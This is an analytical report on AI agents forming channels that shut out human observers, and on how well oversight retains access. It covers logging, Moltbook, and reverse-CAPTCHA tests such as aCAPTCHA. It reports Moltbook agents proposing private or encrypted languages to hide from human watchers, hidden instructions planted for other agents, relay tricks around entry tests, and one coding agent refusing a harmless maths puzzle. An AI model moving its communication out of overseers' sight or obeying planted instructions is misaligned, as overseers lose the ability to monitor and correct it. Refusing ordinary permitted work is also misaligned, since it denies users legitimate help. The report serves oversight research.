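# Can AI agents build spaces that exclude human observers, and can oversight keep access?

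## What it means to shut people out of a channel between agents

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) chooses and takes actions, such as sending requests, editing files or posting messages. Many of those messages now go to other agents. Companies have published standards for messaging between agents, enthusiasts have opened forums meant only for agents, and some developers have written tests that are supposed to admit agents and reject people.

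These efforts raise the technical question of whether anyone can build an online space that agents can use and people cannot. They also raise a question of control, which is whether the people responsible for the agents could still find out what the agents write there and step in. The answers can differ, because "agent-only" may describe a forum that anyone can read, an encrypted link between two companies, or a shared file that nobody thought of as a means of communication.

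### The path of a message

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop of planning a step, acting, and observing the outcome. A language model cannot do this alone because it only takes in and produces text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back in. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gives it instructions. A script is a program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. Under Reid and colleagues' definition, a program without the loop is not an agent.

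Suppose a company's agent is buying office chairs and writes to a furniture seller's agent to ask for a discount. The harness sends the operator's instructions and the task history to the model, which usually runs on the computers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model's output contains the wording of the message and a command to send it. So before the message is sent, it exists in readable form on both the provider's and the operator's computers. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note more generally in *Visibility into AI Agents* that whoever runs an AI system for its users can by default see all its inputs and outputs.

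The harness then sends the message, either straight to the seller or through a platform such as a marketplace, a forum or a messaging service. The platform's staff can read the message unless the two sides use end-to-end encryption, which only the endpoints (the machines where a message is written or read) can undo. Chan and colleagues note that an outside service learns only about the outputs that concern it. Even without encryption, then, a forum's owner sees the post but not the instructions that led to it.

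The seller's operator then receives the message, and the seller's harness passes it to a model, which may belong to another provider. A "private" exchange between two agents can therefore pass through five organisations: two operators, two providers and a platform. In this ordinary set-up, end-to-end encryption prevents the platform from reading the exchange, but not the other four.

Someone who can read a message as it passes may have no record of it a month later. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to log their own activity automatically and in detail, which nobody can do with human employees. Providers keep logs too. By default, OpenAI keeps records that may include prompts and responses for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and data passed to an outside service falls under that service's own rules. For businesses that connect to its models directly,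 Anthropic deletes data within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, suspected violations and special agreements (*How long do you store my organization's data?*). An investigator who wants a whole exchange may have to ask several organisations before their records are deleted.

If an operator downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, no model provider holds a copy of the agents' messages. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could still notice very large deployments from the resources they use. However, these companies couldn't tell from resource use what the agents wrote.

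The other gap is between the two operators. Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open standard for messages between agents, and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is meant for systems that are "potentially opaque" to one another. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, each side gets a card describing the other agent, an identifier for the task and a report on its progress, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The chair buyer can read every word from the seller's agent and still not know that the agent had instructions to stall until Friday.

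### Four kinds of exclusion

A channel (any place or link through which agents exchange messages) can exclude people in four ways, and each has an everyday counterpart.

- **People cannot post.** Spectators in a courtroom hear every word and may not speak.
- **People cannot read.** Anyone can drop a note into a locked suggestion box, but only the keyholder sees the notes.
- **People cannot understand what they read.** Two passengers on a train talk in a language that nobody else in the carriage knows.
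- **People do not know the channel exists.** Friends plan a surprise party in a group chat that the guest of honour has never heard of.

People can be kept from posting in a channel, reading it, or understanding it, and any of these can happen without the others. On Moltbook, a forum meant for agents, people could read the posts, but only agents were supposed to write them. With a suggestion box, people can submit notes but can't read what others have submitted. A stranger on a train may overhear a conversation in a language they don't know. They could record it and find a translator later, so a failure to understand may be temporary in a way that a lost encryption key is not.

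Agents mostly write to one another in ordinary language today. Reid and colleagues call it somewhat fortuitous that the agents' reasoning is readable, because the models learned from human writing, and further training towards other goals may push them to forms that are more efficient and less legible. People can also fail to follow plain English when there is too much of it. When dozens of agents hand pieces of a task to one another, no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning, and reviewers tire and start to approve things by reflex. Understanding is a matter of degree, and it depends partly on whether reviewers have decent tools for searching and summarising the logs.

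People can be shut out of a channel because they don't know it exists, even if nothing restricts access to it. Reid and colleagues count as a link anything through which one agent affects another, including a file that both read and write. Two office assistants working for different colleagues can therefore become linked through a shared calendar without anyone having planned it. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment, the agents built a public code repository as a contact point for agents elsewhere, and included files for other machines to discover. Anyone can open a public repository, but only if they know it is there. Supervisors won't ask for the logs of a channel they have never heard of, whereas they can at least demand the keys to an encrypted channel they know about or shut it down.

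### Who a party is, and what it is

A service that wants to keep people out has to establish what kind of thing is connecting to it. Most security technology was built to establish who is connecting, using credentials such as keys, tokens or certificates. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *ACAPTCHA* that an operator can enrol a person, a script and an agent and give all three the same kind of token, so a service that checks only the token cannot tell them apart.

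A participant's description of itself does not show that it is an agent. Under the A2A standard, an agent's card lists its abilities, but the operator fills in the list, and neither the standard nor the registry of cards requires any proof. A person could therefore publish a card claiming to be a highly capable agent.

A test of ability may show that something with an agent's abilities produced the answer without showing whose agent it was. Which of these matters more depends on the purpose. The owner of an agent-only forum needs to know whether an agent is posting, while someone tracing a fraudulent order needs to know who is behind it so that the operator can be held responsible. For this reason, Chan and colleagues propose identifiers that tie an agent's actions to its user, its developers and the company running it. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation on the open internet cannot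 assume it knows whose agent it is dealing with, or even that the other party is an AI.

### The CAPTCHA and its inversion

The CAPTCHA, familiar as the distorted word that a website asks a visitor to type, is the best-known test of whether a party is a human or a program, rather than who it is. *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (von Ahn, Blum and Langford, 2004) defines it as a test that a computer can generate automatically and that most people can pass but current programs cannot.

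Their example of why one is needed is an online poll that Slashdot ran in November 1999 on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and the next day students at MIT wrote their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school got fewer than 1,000. Slashdot had recorded voters' internet addresses to prevent repeat voting, but this did not stop the programs.

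von Ahn and colleagues also separate a barrier from a request. A website could already carry a tag asking search engines' programs to stay away, but the tag amounts to "no bots, please". Large companies respected it, and nothing stopped anyone else. A notice reading "agents only" has the same standing until some mechanism backs it up.

A CAPTCHA keeps programs out by relying on an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues argued in *CAPTCHA* that any program with high success on such a test could be used to solve the underlying problem, much as breaking a cipher may require solving an open problem in mathematics. The test therefore works only until the problem is solved. By 2004, Malik and Mori had a program that passed Yahoo's test more than 80 per cent of the time. Better programs later beat the text and image versions generally, and Xu and colleagues recount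 that Google and Cloudflare moved from setting puzzles to scoring how visitors behave.

An entry test, also called a reverse CAPTCHA, sets a task that is easy for an agent and hard for a person, usually by limiting the time. A language model can read a page of dense technical prose and answer a question about it in seconds, while a person needs minutes. Xu and colleagues' aCAPTCHA is a test of this type. It also has to reject scripts, so it can't rely on plain arithmetic, which a script can do faster than any agent. Xu and colleagues expect the gap between models and people to widen because models keep getting faster and human reading speed does not change, which is plausible for a person working unaided.

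### The relay problem

A person who has an agent can pass any entry test for an agents' forum that the agent can pass. They can do this with a relay, in which a machine they control receives the test, passes it to the agent, and returns the agent's answer. The service receives a correct answer within the time limit and grants access, which the person then uses.

Shortening the test's time limit does little to keep people out, because the agent does the solving. Repeating the test before every post does not help much either, because the agent can keep answering while the person decides what to post. The person does not even need to take over the account. An operator can tell an agent what to write and read what it brings back, which is how people already use agents.

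Xu and colleagues consider the case of a person helped by a language model. They argue that a person who takes part in any step will be too slow, and that a model that does every step alone is by definition an agent. This seems right about who solved the puzzle, but it does not settle who holds the access afterwards. They also list the case of a person who uses outside tools to meet every requirement in time, and accept that the test's design cannot exclude such a person.

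Ordinary CAPTCHAs have the reverse weakness, as spammers have long paid people to solve the puzzles for their programs. Every puzzle solved this way takes human labour, while a person who relays an entry test to a model needs only a few seconds of the model's time.

The argument applies to any test that can be passed by giving a correct answer, but not to a check for a secret that only one particular machine holds. Even when it applies, a person gets only the access that an agent in the same position would have, which might include the forum but not encrypted messages between two other members.

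### Onlookers and overseers

So far "people" has meant anyone who is not an agent, but that group includes both onlookers and overseers. An onlooker has no special standing, such as a member of the public, a journalist or a rival firm. An overseer has authority over an operator, a platform or a provider, such as a company's own security team, a provider's safety reviewers, a regulator or a court. For Reid and colleagues, oversight means that the people responsible can see what agents are doing, understand it and intervene. A barrier to entering a forum may stop an onlooker, but an overseer does not need to enter, because the messages are also stored on machines whose owners the overseer can instruct.

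The same company can employ both onlookers and overseers. Since 9 June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had an agreement that it would keep nothing. It does this because some misuse shows up only across many requests. By default none of its staff can read the material, so most of them are onlookers to these conversations. The overseers are a small group of approved reviewers who can read it through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags something. A log that they cannot alter records each access.

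In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not keep their prompts and responses and that its staff cannot review them. Automated checks look for patterns across related requests and report the type and severity of a problem, without the text. (Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception.) The customer holds the content and may choose to share it. OpenAI's documentation reserves the right to withdraw these terms from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. While the terms apply, an outside investigator who wants the text has to get it from the customer, which may be the party under investigation.

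An overseer's authority also has limits. The chair buyer's security team can read both sides of the haggling, but it has no authority over the seller's logs. A company can also inspect its own agents thoroughly and miss a pattern that appears only when someone compares its records with those of five other companies. Reid and colleagues treat this as a failure that no single participant can repair.

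Three questions therefore apply to any scheme for closing a channel to people. The first is whether getting through the barrier proves who the party at the other end is, what it is, or only that someone had the right key or answer. The second is which people the barrier shuts out, and whether it stops them from posting, reading, understanding, or knowing that the channel exists. The third is who can still read the messages, on whose authority, and for how long.

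## Moltbook, a forum for agents that people read and entered

Moltbook is an internet forum where AI agents post, comment and vote. Its rules allow people only to watch. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, opened it on 28 January 2026. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that he installed an agent on a new Mac mini, named it Clawd Clawderberg as a tribute to Meta's chief executive, and described to it a Reddit-like forum where only agents could post directly. Schlicht has said he wrote none of the code.

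The Decoder, a news site about AI, twice crossed out and updated the number of agents in the opening of its report on Moltbook, from 35,000 to 150,000 and then to 1,146,946. Meta bought Moltbook six weeks after the launch for an undisclosed price, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit, according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*.

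By then few new agents were registering. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) reports 2,852,409 registered agents on 3 March, and the site's own count in early June was 2,895,874, only 1.5 per cent higher. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted only about 185,000 active agents, roughly one for every sixteen registered, which had written more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The site is still running under Meta.

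### How an agent joins and posts

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people install on their own machines. The operator, called the owner on Moltbook, describes the agent's character and interests in a text file named SOUL.md. To send the agent to Moltbook, the operator gives it a link to a page of instructions. The programmer Simon Willison explained on his blog that this page contains the commands for registering an account and for reading and writing posts.

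*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the procedure. The agent registers with a single request, without proof of identity. Its operator then confirms the account by email and with a public post on X. After that, the agent identifies itself by sending a secret key with each request.

OpenClaw also has a scheduler, called the heartbeat, which wakes the agent at set intervals to work through a checklist. Following Moltbook's instructions, the agent adds a step to this checklist, in which it fetches the latest heartbeat file from Moltbook's server and follows it. At each check, the agent looks at the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next one.

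This arrangement gives Moltbook's operators a good deal of control over the agents, because changing one file changes what thousands of them do. On 8 February the site capped what an agent could do in its first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Advice had much less effect, as Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents mostly ignored the long-standing encouragement to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist.

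An agent therefore needs a person to get into the forum. Moltbook's count in June included 206,839 "human-verified" agents. The label means that a person has claimed the account, not that anyone has checked whether an agent is using it.

### How people posted

People can read the site's pages, but there is no button for writing a post. Agents post through an API, an interface that accepts requests from programs. This stops casual visitors from posting, but a person can send the same requests by hand. Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, did so in the forum's first week by copying the commands from the agents' instructions, and wrote about posting as an agent. The server received a valid key and a message, as it would have from any agent.

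Most people did not need to go to that trouble, because they could tell their agents what to write. The Astral Codex Ten post *Best Of Moltbook* describes instructions ranging from "post about whatever you want" to a suggested topic to a finished text that the agent posts word for word. Its author doubted that people had dictated everything, because too many comments arrived too quickly and his own agent wrote similar ones when he sent it to the site. One agent was already complaining about posts that seemed to come from humans.

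Scripts also posted on Moltbook. Four accounts produced 131,399 comments, about a third of all comments posted up to 5 February, and nearly all of them appeared on that day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) attributes the accounts to a coordinated bot farm.

### The open database

On 31 January, researchers at the security firm Wiz looked at the code that Moltbook's website sends to every visitor and within minutes had access to the whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site lacked the rules that normally limit what a visitor can see or change. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently, and 404 Media reported that it let anyone take control of the agents and post whatever they wanted. Wiz contacted Schlicht that evening, and he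 had fixed the last of the flaws a little over three hours later.

The database listed 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing limited how many agents one person could register. Wiz concluded that the "revolutionary AI social network was largely humans operating fleets of bots". The number of agents was a poor measure of the number of independent participants, but the figures do not show who composed the posts, since even an agent that acts without supervision has an operator. Even 17,000 may overstate the number of people. Li looked up 18,651 X accounts that owned agents and found that 31 per cent had no followers, which suggests that some people opened accounts just for Moltbook.

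Wiz also found the keys of all the registered agents. Anyone who had copied them could have posted as any agent, including the most popular ones. The researchers were able to edit an existing post too, so for a time a post from a real agent's account might not have contained what the agent wrote.

The database also held 4,060 private conversations between agents. Moltbook stored them without encryption, and some contained passwords for other services, including keys to OpenAI accounts that one agent had passed to another. People browsing the forum could not see the private messages, but whoever ran the database could read them at any time, and for a few days so could anyone who knew where to look.

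### The lobster puzzle

Wiz noted that Moltbook could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. In February the site added a test that an account must pass before its new post becomes publicly visible. The test is a simple arithmetic problem about lobsters, written in garbled text. A puzzle in this style might read: "A lOb-StEr cAr^rIeS tWeL/vE pEbB-lEs aNd dRo^pS fO-uR, hOw mA/nY aRe lE^fT?" The answer is 8.

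A language model can immediately read the text despite the stray symbols, while a simple script that looks for ordinary words or digits would fail. A person can also solve the problem, because the words are still legible and the arithmetic is at primary-school level. The only obstacle for a person is the time limit, which can be bypassed with a relay.

Zerhoudi and colleagues date the puzzle to 25 February, when it appeared in a new version of the instructions. Most posts from the week before already carried a "verified" mark, however, so some form of check was probably running earlier. The researchers compared the seven days before and after that date. Posts rose from about 12,200 to 31,600 a day, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 per cent. They conclude that the check did not reduce spam. But the same update also relaxed Moltbook's rules on following other agents, which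 may have caused some of the increase.

Their figures also allow a more favourable reading. The share of posts with the "verified" mark fell from 60 to 28 per cent, while two thirds were left pending. But the number of verified posts rose only from roughly 7,300 to 8,700 a day, so the puzzle seems to have held back most of the surge in posts. The spam figures appear to include pending posts, and if so, they are weak evidence of what visitors saw. Nobody knows who was behind the pending posts. They may have come from scripts, people who gave up, or genuine agents with outdated instructions.

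### Telling people from agents by their timing

The puzzle was introduced too late to apply to the posts that had made Moltbook famous. Ning Li, a management scholar at Tsinghua University, tried to work out from the public record which of those posts had a person behind them.

Li's method relies on the heartbeat. An agent that wakes every four hours should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent at irregular times. For each account with at least five posts, Li measured the gaps between successive posts, leaving out comments because an agent may reply as soon as someone mentions it. Li then divided the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean to get the coefficient of variation, which measures how uneven the gaps are.

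Suppose one agent's posts come 4.0, 4.2, 3.8, 4.1 and 3.9 hours apart. The mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.14 hours, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.04. Another agent's gaps are 0.5, 12, 0.5, 1 and 6 hours, which also average 4 hours but have a standard deviation of 4.5 hours and a coefficient of about 1.1. Li would class the first agent as autonomous because its coefficient is below 0.5, and the second as human-influenced because its coefficient is above 1.0.

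The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents in the forum's first two weeks. Only 9,838 of the agents had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15.3 per cent were classified as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, and 29.9 per cent as in between.

A person can steer what an agent writes without changing when it posts. An operator might edit SOUL.md to say that the agent is the prophet of a new religion and should look for converts. The agent then posts a sermon on schedule every four hours for a week. Its coefficient is close to zero, so Li's method classes it as autonomous, although the idea was the operator's. Nobody at Moltbook could detect this from the site's records because, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out, files like SOUL.md stay on the operator's machine.

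Li accepts that an operator can have an agent advertise on a regular schedule and someone could imitate a heartbeat by timing their prompts. Li also tested whether accounts with irregular timing wrote more promotional or theatrical posts, and found no significant association. Li takes this to mean that timing and content capture different sides of human influence, but the result is equally consistent with timing having little to do with who chose the content.

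The method can also make the opposite error and detect human involvement where there was none. An agent decides at each check whether to post. If it posts with the same probability *p* each time, the coefficient is the square root of 1 − *p*. An agent that posts at half its checks therefore scores about 0.7 and is not classed as autonomous, even if nobody has touched it since it was set up. To score below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks.

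The heartbeat itself changed during the study, too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found from archived copies of the instructions that on 5 February Moltbook shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent with four gaps of four hours followed by twenty of half an hour scores 1.2, which counts as human-influenced. In their own data, 99 of the 100 most active agents had irregular timing, yet these were plainly automated: the busiest made 58,995 posts and comments, typically about a hundredth of a second apart. (This measure includes comments, so it is not a direct test of Li's.)

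### The shutdown as a check

Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against, so relied mainly on a natural experiment. After the discovery of the open database, Moltbook went offline and cancelled every agent's key, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concludes that human-influenced agents came back first, as expected if the method identified them correctly.

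This has several problems. Elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that the heartbeat agents resumed posting before human operators returned. Li also writes that the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are 68 hours apart. A start on 1 February, the date in the introduction, would fit. Every agent also needed a new key, so an agent's early return may show only that its operator was paying attention.

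A more serious problem is that the shutdown can inflate the coefficient. If an agent posts exactly every four hours except for one 44-hour gap while the site is down, ten ordinary gaps and the long one give a mean of 7.6 hours, a standard deviation of 11.5 hours and a coefficient of 1.5. Li describes removing gaps of under a second but does not mention removing this one. If it stayed in, perfectly regular agents that posted on both sides of the shutdown would look human-influenced, and the accounts that returned quickly would include many of them. In that case, the shutdown may have created the pattern that Li uses it to confirm.

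Li's results for shorter periods support the same conclusion. Li classified 47.9 per cent of the accounts analysed as autonomous from 3 to 6 February, a window that begins with the restart, and 39.3 per cent from 7 to 10 February, both far above the 15.3 per cent for the whole fortnight. Li attributes part of the difference to short windows, which hide slow changes in an agent's habits. Still, the 15.3 per cent is best read as the share of frequent posters that kept a steady rhythm, not as an estimate of how many agents acted on their own.

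### Six viral episodes

Li then applied the method to six themes that had spread from Moltbook to newspapers worldwide. For each theme, Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, checked how regularly its author posted, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
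|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Manifestos against humanity | In between | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
| A secret language | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

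None of the six themes began with an account that Li could class as autonomous. Li counted a theme as human-seeded if its first author posted irregularly or if the theme became less than half as common after the shutdown. The "my human" posts show why the second condition is weak. Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, so agents could write these posts without prompting from an operator. But these posts fell more steeply than posts about consciousness, the lobster religion or cryptocurrency. Other changes when the site restarted, including which agents were present, could also make a theme less common.

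The keyword search is also a rough way to find where a theme began. Its search terms for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought the post looked like careful human writing, but a language model could easily produce one like it. Nothing shows that the thousands of later posts on the theme came from it.

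Better evidence of staging comes from people who investigated particular posts. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Stewart found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) is more cautious about the forum as a whole, arguing that public traces alone cannot show how much of the activity humans prompted and how much the agents did on their own.

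### Posts asking for privacy

In the forum's first days, an agent published a post titled "The humans are screenshotting us". Platformer reports that other agents responded by proposing an agent-only language for talking privately. Another widely shared post called on agents to create an end-to-end encrypted language. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said the agents were even discussing "how to speak privately" and called the site the most incredible thing of its kind he had seen recently. Elon Musk described it as "the very early stages of the singularity".

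The alarmed interpretation is that agents had noticed their observers and begun to look for a way to avoid them. This doesn't require the agents to be conscious or resentful. OpenClaw agents can run commands and open accounts, so an agent that writes about setting up a private channel may also be able to set one up. Agents also read one another's posts, and some posts are written to exploit this. Li cites a count by the Simula Research Laboratory, which found hidden instructions aimed at other agents in 2.6 per cent of the content.

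Sceptics had different explanations for different posts. At least one of the most famous, the call for a secret language, was a hoax that people staged using the site's security holes, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Other posts may have followed an operator's prompt. Moltbook's instructions also invited agents to start discussions about life as an agent, and being watched by humans is an obvious topic for such a discussion. The models had also learned to write from a great deal of science fiction and Reddit. Willison told the New York Times that he enjoyed watching the bots get one another to sound like the computers in old science fiction.

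That last explanation seems right for much of what the agents wrote. Astral Codex Ten's author had an agent that produced the usual Moltbook style without a script, which supports it. But the explanation only covers where the words came from, and an agent playing a conspirator could still act like one if it had the tools.

The stronger reason to doubt that anything came of these proposals is that the agents talked to one another so little. To agree on a code, two parties have to answer each other several times. In the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, 91.4 per cent of authors never commented under their own posts, and in 85.6 per cent of threads no comment received a reply. Only 3.3 per cent of the interactions between agents went both ways. A small group could still have organised itself without showing up in these averages, and later agents with better memories may be more persistent.

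The calls for secrecy were public and mostly in plain English, and the post about screenshots addressed the human observers. The only private channel on Moltbook was direct messages, which the site's staff could read. Hiding messages from the staff would have required encryption with keys held outside the forum.

Outsiders cannot recover the instruction behind a given post from Moltbook itself. For the post about screenshots, the instruction would be in the operator's files and, for a time, in the records of the company that ran the model. If that company was OpenAI or Anthropic on standard business terms, it would normally have deleted its copy by early March 2026.

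## Timed tests that agents pass and people fail: aCAPTCHA and Proof-of-Agentness

Moltbook's lobster puzzle was one of many entry tests that developers wrote in early 2026. Most of the others came from hobbyists and small companies, and nearly all relied on how fast computers calculate.

### Tests that a short script can pass

These tests often use SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any text or number into a string of 64 characters. A laptop does this in a tiny fraction of a second, while a person with pencil and paper would need many hours. BOTCHA, a free software package for websites, includes a speed test that gives visitors half a second to hash five numbers, plus an allowance for slow connections. Clawptcha offers either a chain of five hashes to compute in under a second or a button to click within 100 milliseconds, when people typically take about 250. Its makers advertise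 that 99.97 per cent of bots and 0.01 per cent of humans pass, but they don't explain where these figures come from.

A language model can't reliably compute a hash without running code, so an agent passes a hashing test by running a few lines that anyone else could run too. In March 2026 a developer who goes by LZK opened a waiting list meant only for agents. To join, an agent had to hash a string and send back the result with an email address. A reader of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, replied with a short piece of code that does this from any web browser. LZK didn't mind, because the test was meant to remove the sign-up button for non-technical visitors, and anyone who could write such a script was the kind of developer LZK wanted on the list.

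Xu and colleagues looked at five tests of this type and argue that a ten-line script can solve each of them, so a pass shows only that the visitor is automated. Their argument is somewhat weaker for tests that describe their calculations in varied English, because a script then needs some way to interpret the wording. A guestbook that is also called BOTCHA uses this kind of test, giving the visitor 30 seconds to carry out instructions such as flipping all the bits in a certain stretch of data. Its makers say it is not for "humans using AI", but the same page offers a ready-made instruction for people to paste into any agent.

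Even developers who know the objection don't always address it. Pechnicki, in *Academics Just Formalized "Reverse CAPTCHAs"*, presents the software library imrobot as a working version of Xu and colleagues' idea. The web page lists steps in a format made for programs, such as reversing a string, shifting its letters and hashing it, and the visitor can follow them all without any reasoning.

### Browser Use's garbled puzzle

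Browser Use, a company that makes browsing tools for agents, wanted to keep scripts out. Secilmis explains in *Prove You Are a Robot* that the company's server randomly picked a type of maths problem, the numbers and a language. It spelled out the numbers in that language, then scrambled the capitals and spacing and scattered symbols through the text.

The published example puzzle uses Toki Pona, an invented language with a very small vocabulary. Two trains start 100 miles apart and approach each other at a combined speed of 118 miles per hour, while a bird flies back and forth between them at 116 miles per hour. The trains meet after 100/118 of an hour, so the bird covers 116 × 100/118, or about 98.31 miles. An agent that solved its puzzle in time received a key to the company's service.

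Readers on Hacker News soon objected that a person could paste the puzzle into a chatbot, or let an agent earn the key and then use it themselves. In *Prove you are a robot*, the test's builder, lukasec, answered that both were fine. The company wanted to let agents sign up without human help and to stop scripts from collecting free keys in bulk. People could still register on the ordinary website.

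The same discussion contains rare first-hand reports of people and agents trying an entry test. One reader solved a puzzle with Chinese numerals by hand, although an agent had to point out that the reader had mistaken the character for "one", a horizontal stroke, for a dash. Another remarked that to 100 million people or more, this would just look like a slightly jumbled maths problem. The coding agent Claude Code refused one reader's puzzle as an apparent breach of its usage policy, and a Gemma 4 model got stuck in a loop. The test could therefore admit a patient person and reject an agent.

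By August 2026 Browser Use had retired it. The company now tells people to create a key themselves and hand it to their agent.

### How aCAPTCHA works

Xu and colleagues' aCAPTCHA, from March 2026, is a more careful attempt to keep out both people and scripts. An agent has to show three abilities within a time limit. *Action* means doing things in a given setting, such as sending requests to a website. *Reasoning* means understanding text, drawing inferences and planning. *Memory* means keeping information from one round of the test to the next.

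| Party | Action | Reasoning | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary script | Yes | No | Yes |
| Script that only forwards text to a language model | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Person with unlimited time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person within the time limit | No | No | No |

The definition classifies visitors only by what they can do, because a website can't see how they work internally. Under it, a script that gains the missing abilities counts as an agent, however its developer built it, and a person differs from an agent only in speed.

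The test has three rounds. In each one, the server sends a dense technical report and a question with a short answer, and the visitor has 15 seconds to reply. The second report refers to the first without repeating the answer, for example as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous". The third report refers to both earlier ones. A visitor therefore can't have three helpers work on the rounds at the same time. One wrong or late answer ends the session.

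Xu and colleagues publish a sample first round from biochemistry. The visitor gets a report on five enzymes that gave unusual readings and has to name the one whose deviation persisted. One reading did not recur, another corrected itself, a third came from interference in the sample, and a fourth disappeared when other laboratories repeated the measurement. Only PFK1 kept its deviation in three separate trials. The report also mentions an early assessment that blamed a different enzyme, to catch readers who stop too soon.

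The reports are supposed to defeat scripts by never labelling the right answer and by spreading the evidence over several paragraphs. The sample doesn't quite do this. Of the sentences that name an enzyme, the one about PFK1 shares the most words with the question, so a script that counted matching words would probably find it. Another question is about the enzyme's "alert tier", a phrase that occurs once in the report, right next to the answer, "amber".

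Xu and colleagues offer a proof that aCAPTCHA is sound, but the proof assumes that any party lacking one of the three abilities will almost certainly fail within the time limit, which is nearly the same as the conclusion. The original CAPTCHA argument was stronger because it tied the test to a separate problem that researchers had tried and failed to solve. Support for aCAPTCHA has to come from trials instead, and Xu and colleagues did not run any scripts against the test.

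The prototype is also small, with 20 sets of reports and 180 questions in total, so a script that stored all 180 answers could pass every session without reasoning. Xu and colleagues accept that an operator would have to keep replacing the reports.

### The 148-second calculation

To show that people are too slow, Xu and colleagues add up the time a person needs to read the report, decide on an answer and type it. They measure text in tokens, the pieces in which language models process it, each about three quarters of an English word. The average report has 682 tokens. Published research on reading gives a speed of about 5 tokens a second, a simple decision takes at least 0.35 seconds, and people type about 0.9 tokens a second. For an answer of ten tokens, the calculation is:

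682/5.0 + 0.35 + 10/0.9 ≈ 136.4 + 0.35 + 11.1 ≈ 148 seconds

That is almost ten times the 15-second limit and about 21 times the agent's median of 7.1 seconds. Three rounds would take a person at least 444 seconds, or more than seven minutes.

Xu and colleagues simulated 500 human attempts rather than testing people, drawing the length of the report, the reading speed and the thinking time at random from plausible ranges. The median attempt took about 250 seconds. The simulation adds little to the calculation because it uses the same formula with slower reading and some extra time for thought, so it can't show whether people would find a shortcut that the formula leaves out.

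Xu and colleagues call 148 seconds a strict lower bound, but that figure assumes a report of average length and a person who reads at average speed. With the shortest report, which has 352 tokens, the total is about 82 seconds, or about 47 for someone who reads twice as fast. Both times are far over the limit, so a person who reads every word will almost certainly fail.

The weaker assumption is that people have to read every word. Someone who read the question about the alert tier first and then searched for "tier" in the browser might well answer in 15 seconds. This would be harder in the later rounds, where the reports refer to earlier findings only indirectly. A trial with a few dozen people, free to work however they liked, would settle whether they need to read everything, and Xu and colleagues agree that a human trial would strengthen their case.

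### The trial with one agent

The evidence that agents pass comes from 20 sessions with one agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. It received a task description and the server's address, and worked out the rest on its own. The same model had written the reports and questions, which may have made them easier for it. Xu and colleagues mention trials with several models in the paper's introduction but report results only for this one.

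The paper's pass rate of 90 per cent means that in 18 of the 20 sessions, no round took longer than 15 seconds. The rate measures only time, not whether the answers were right.

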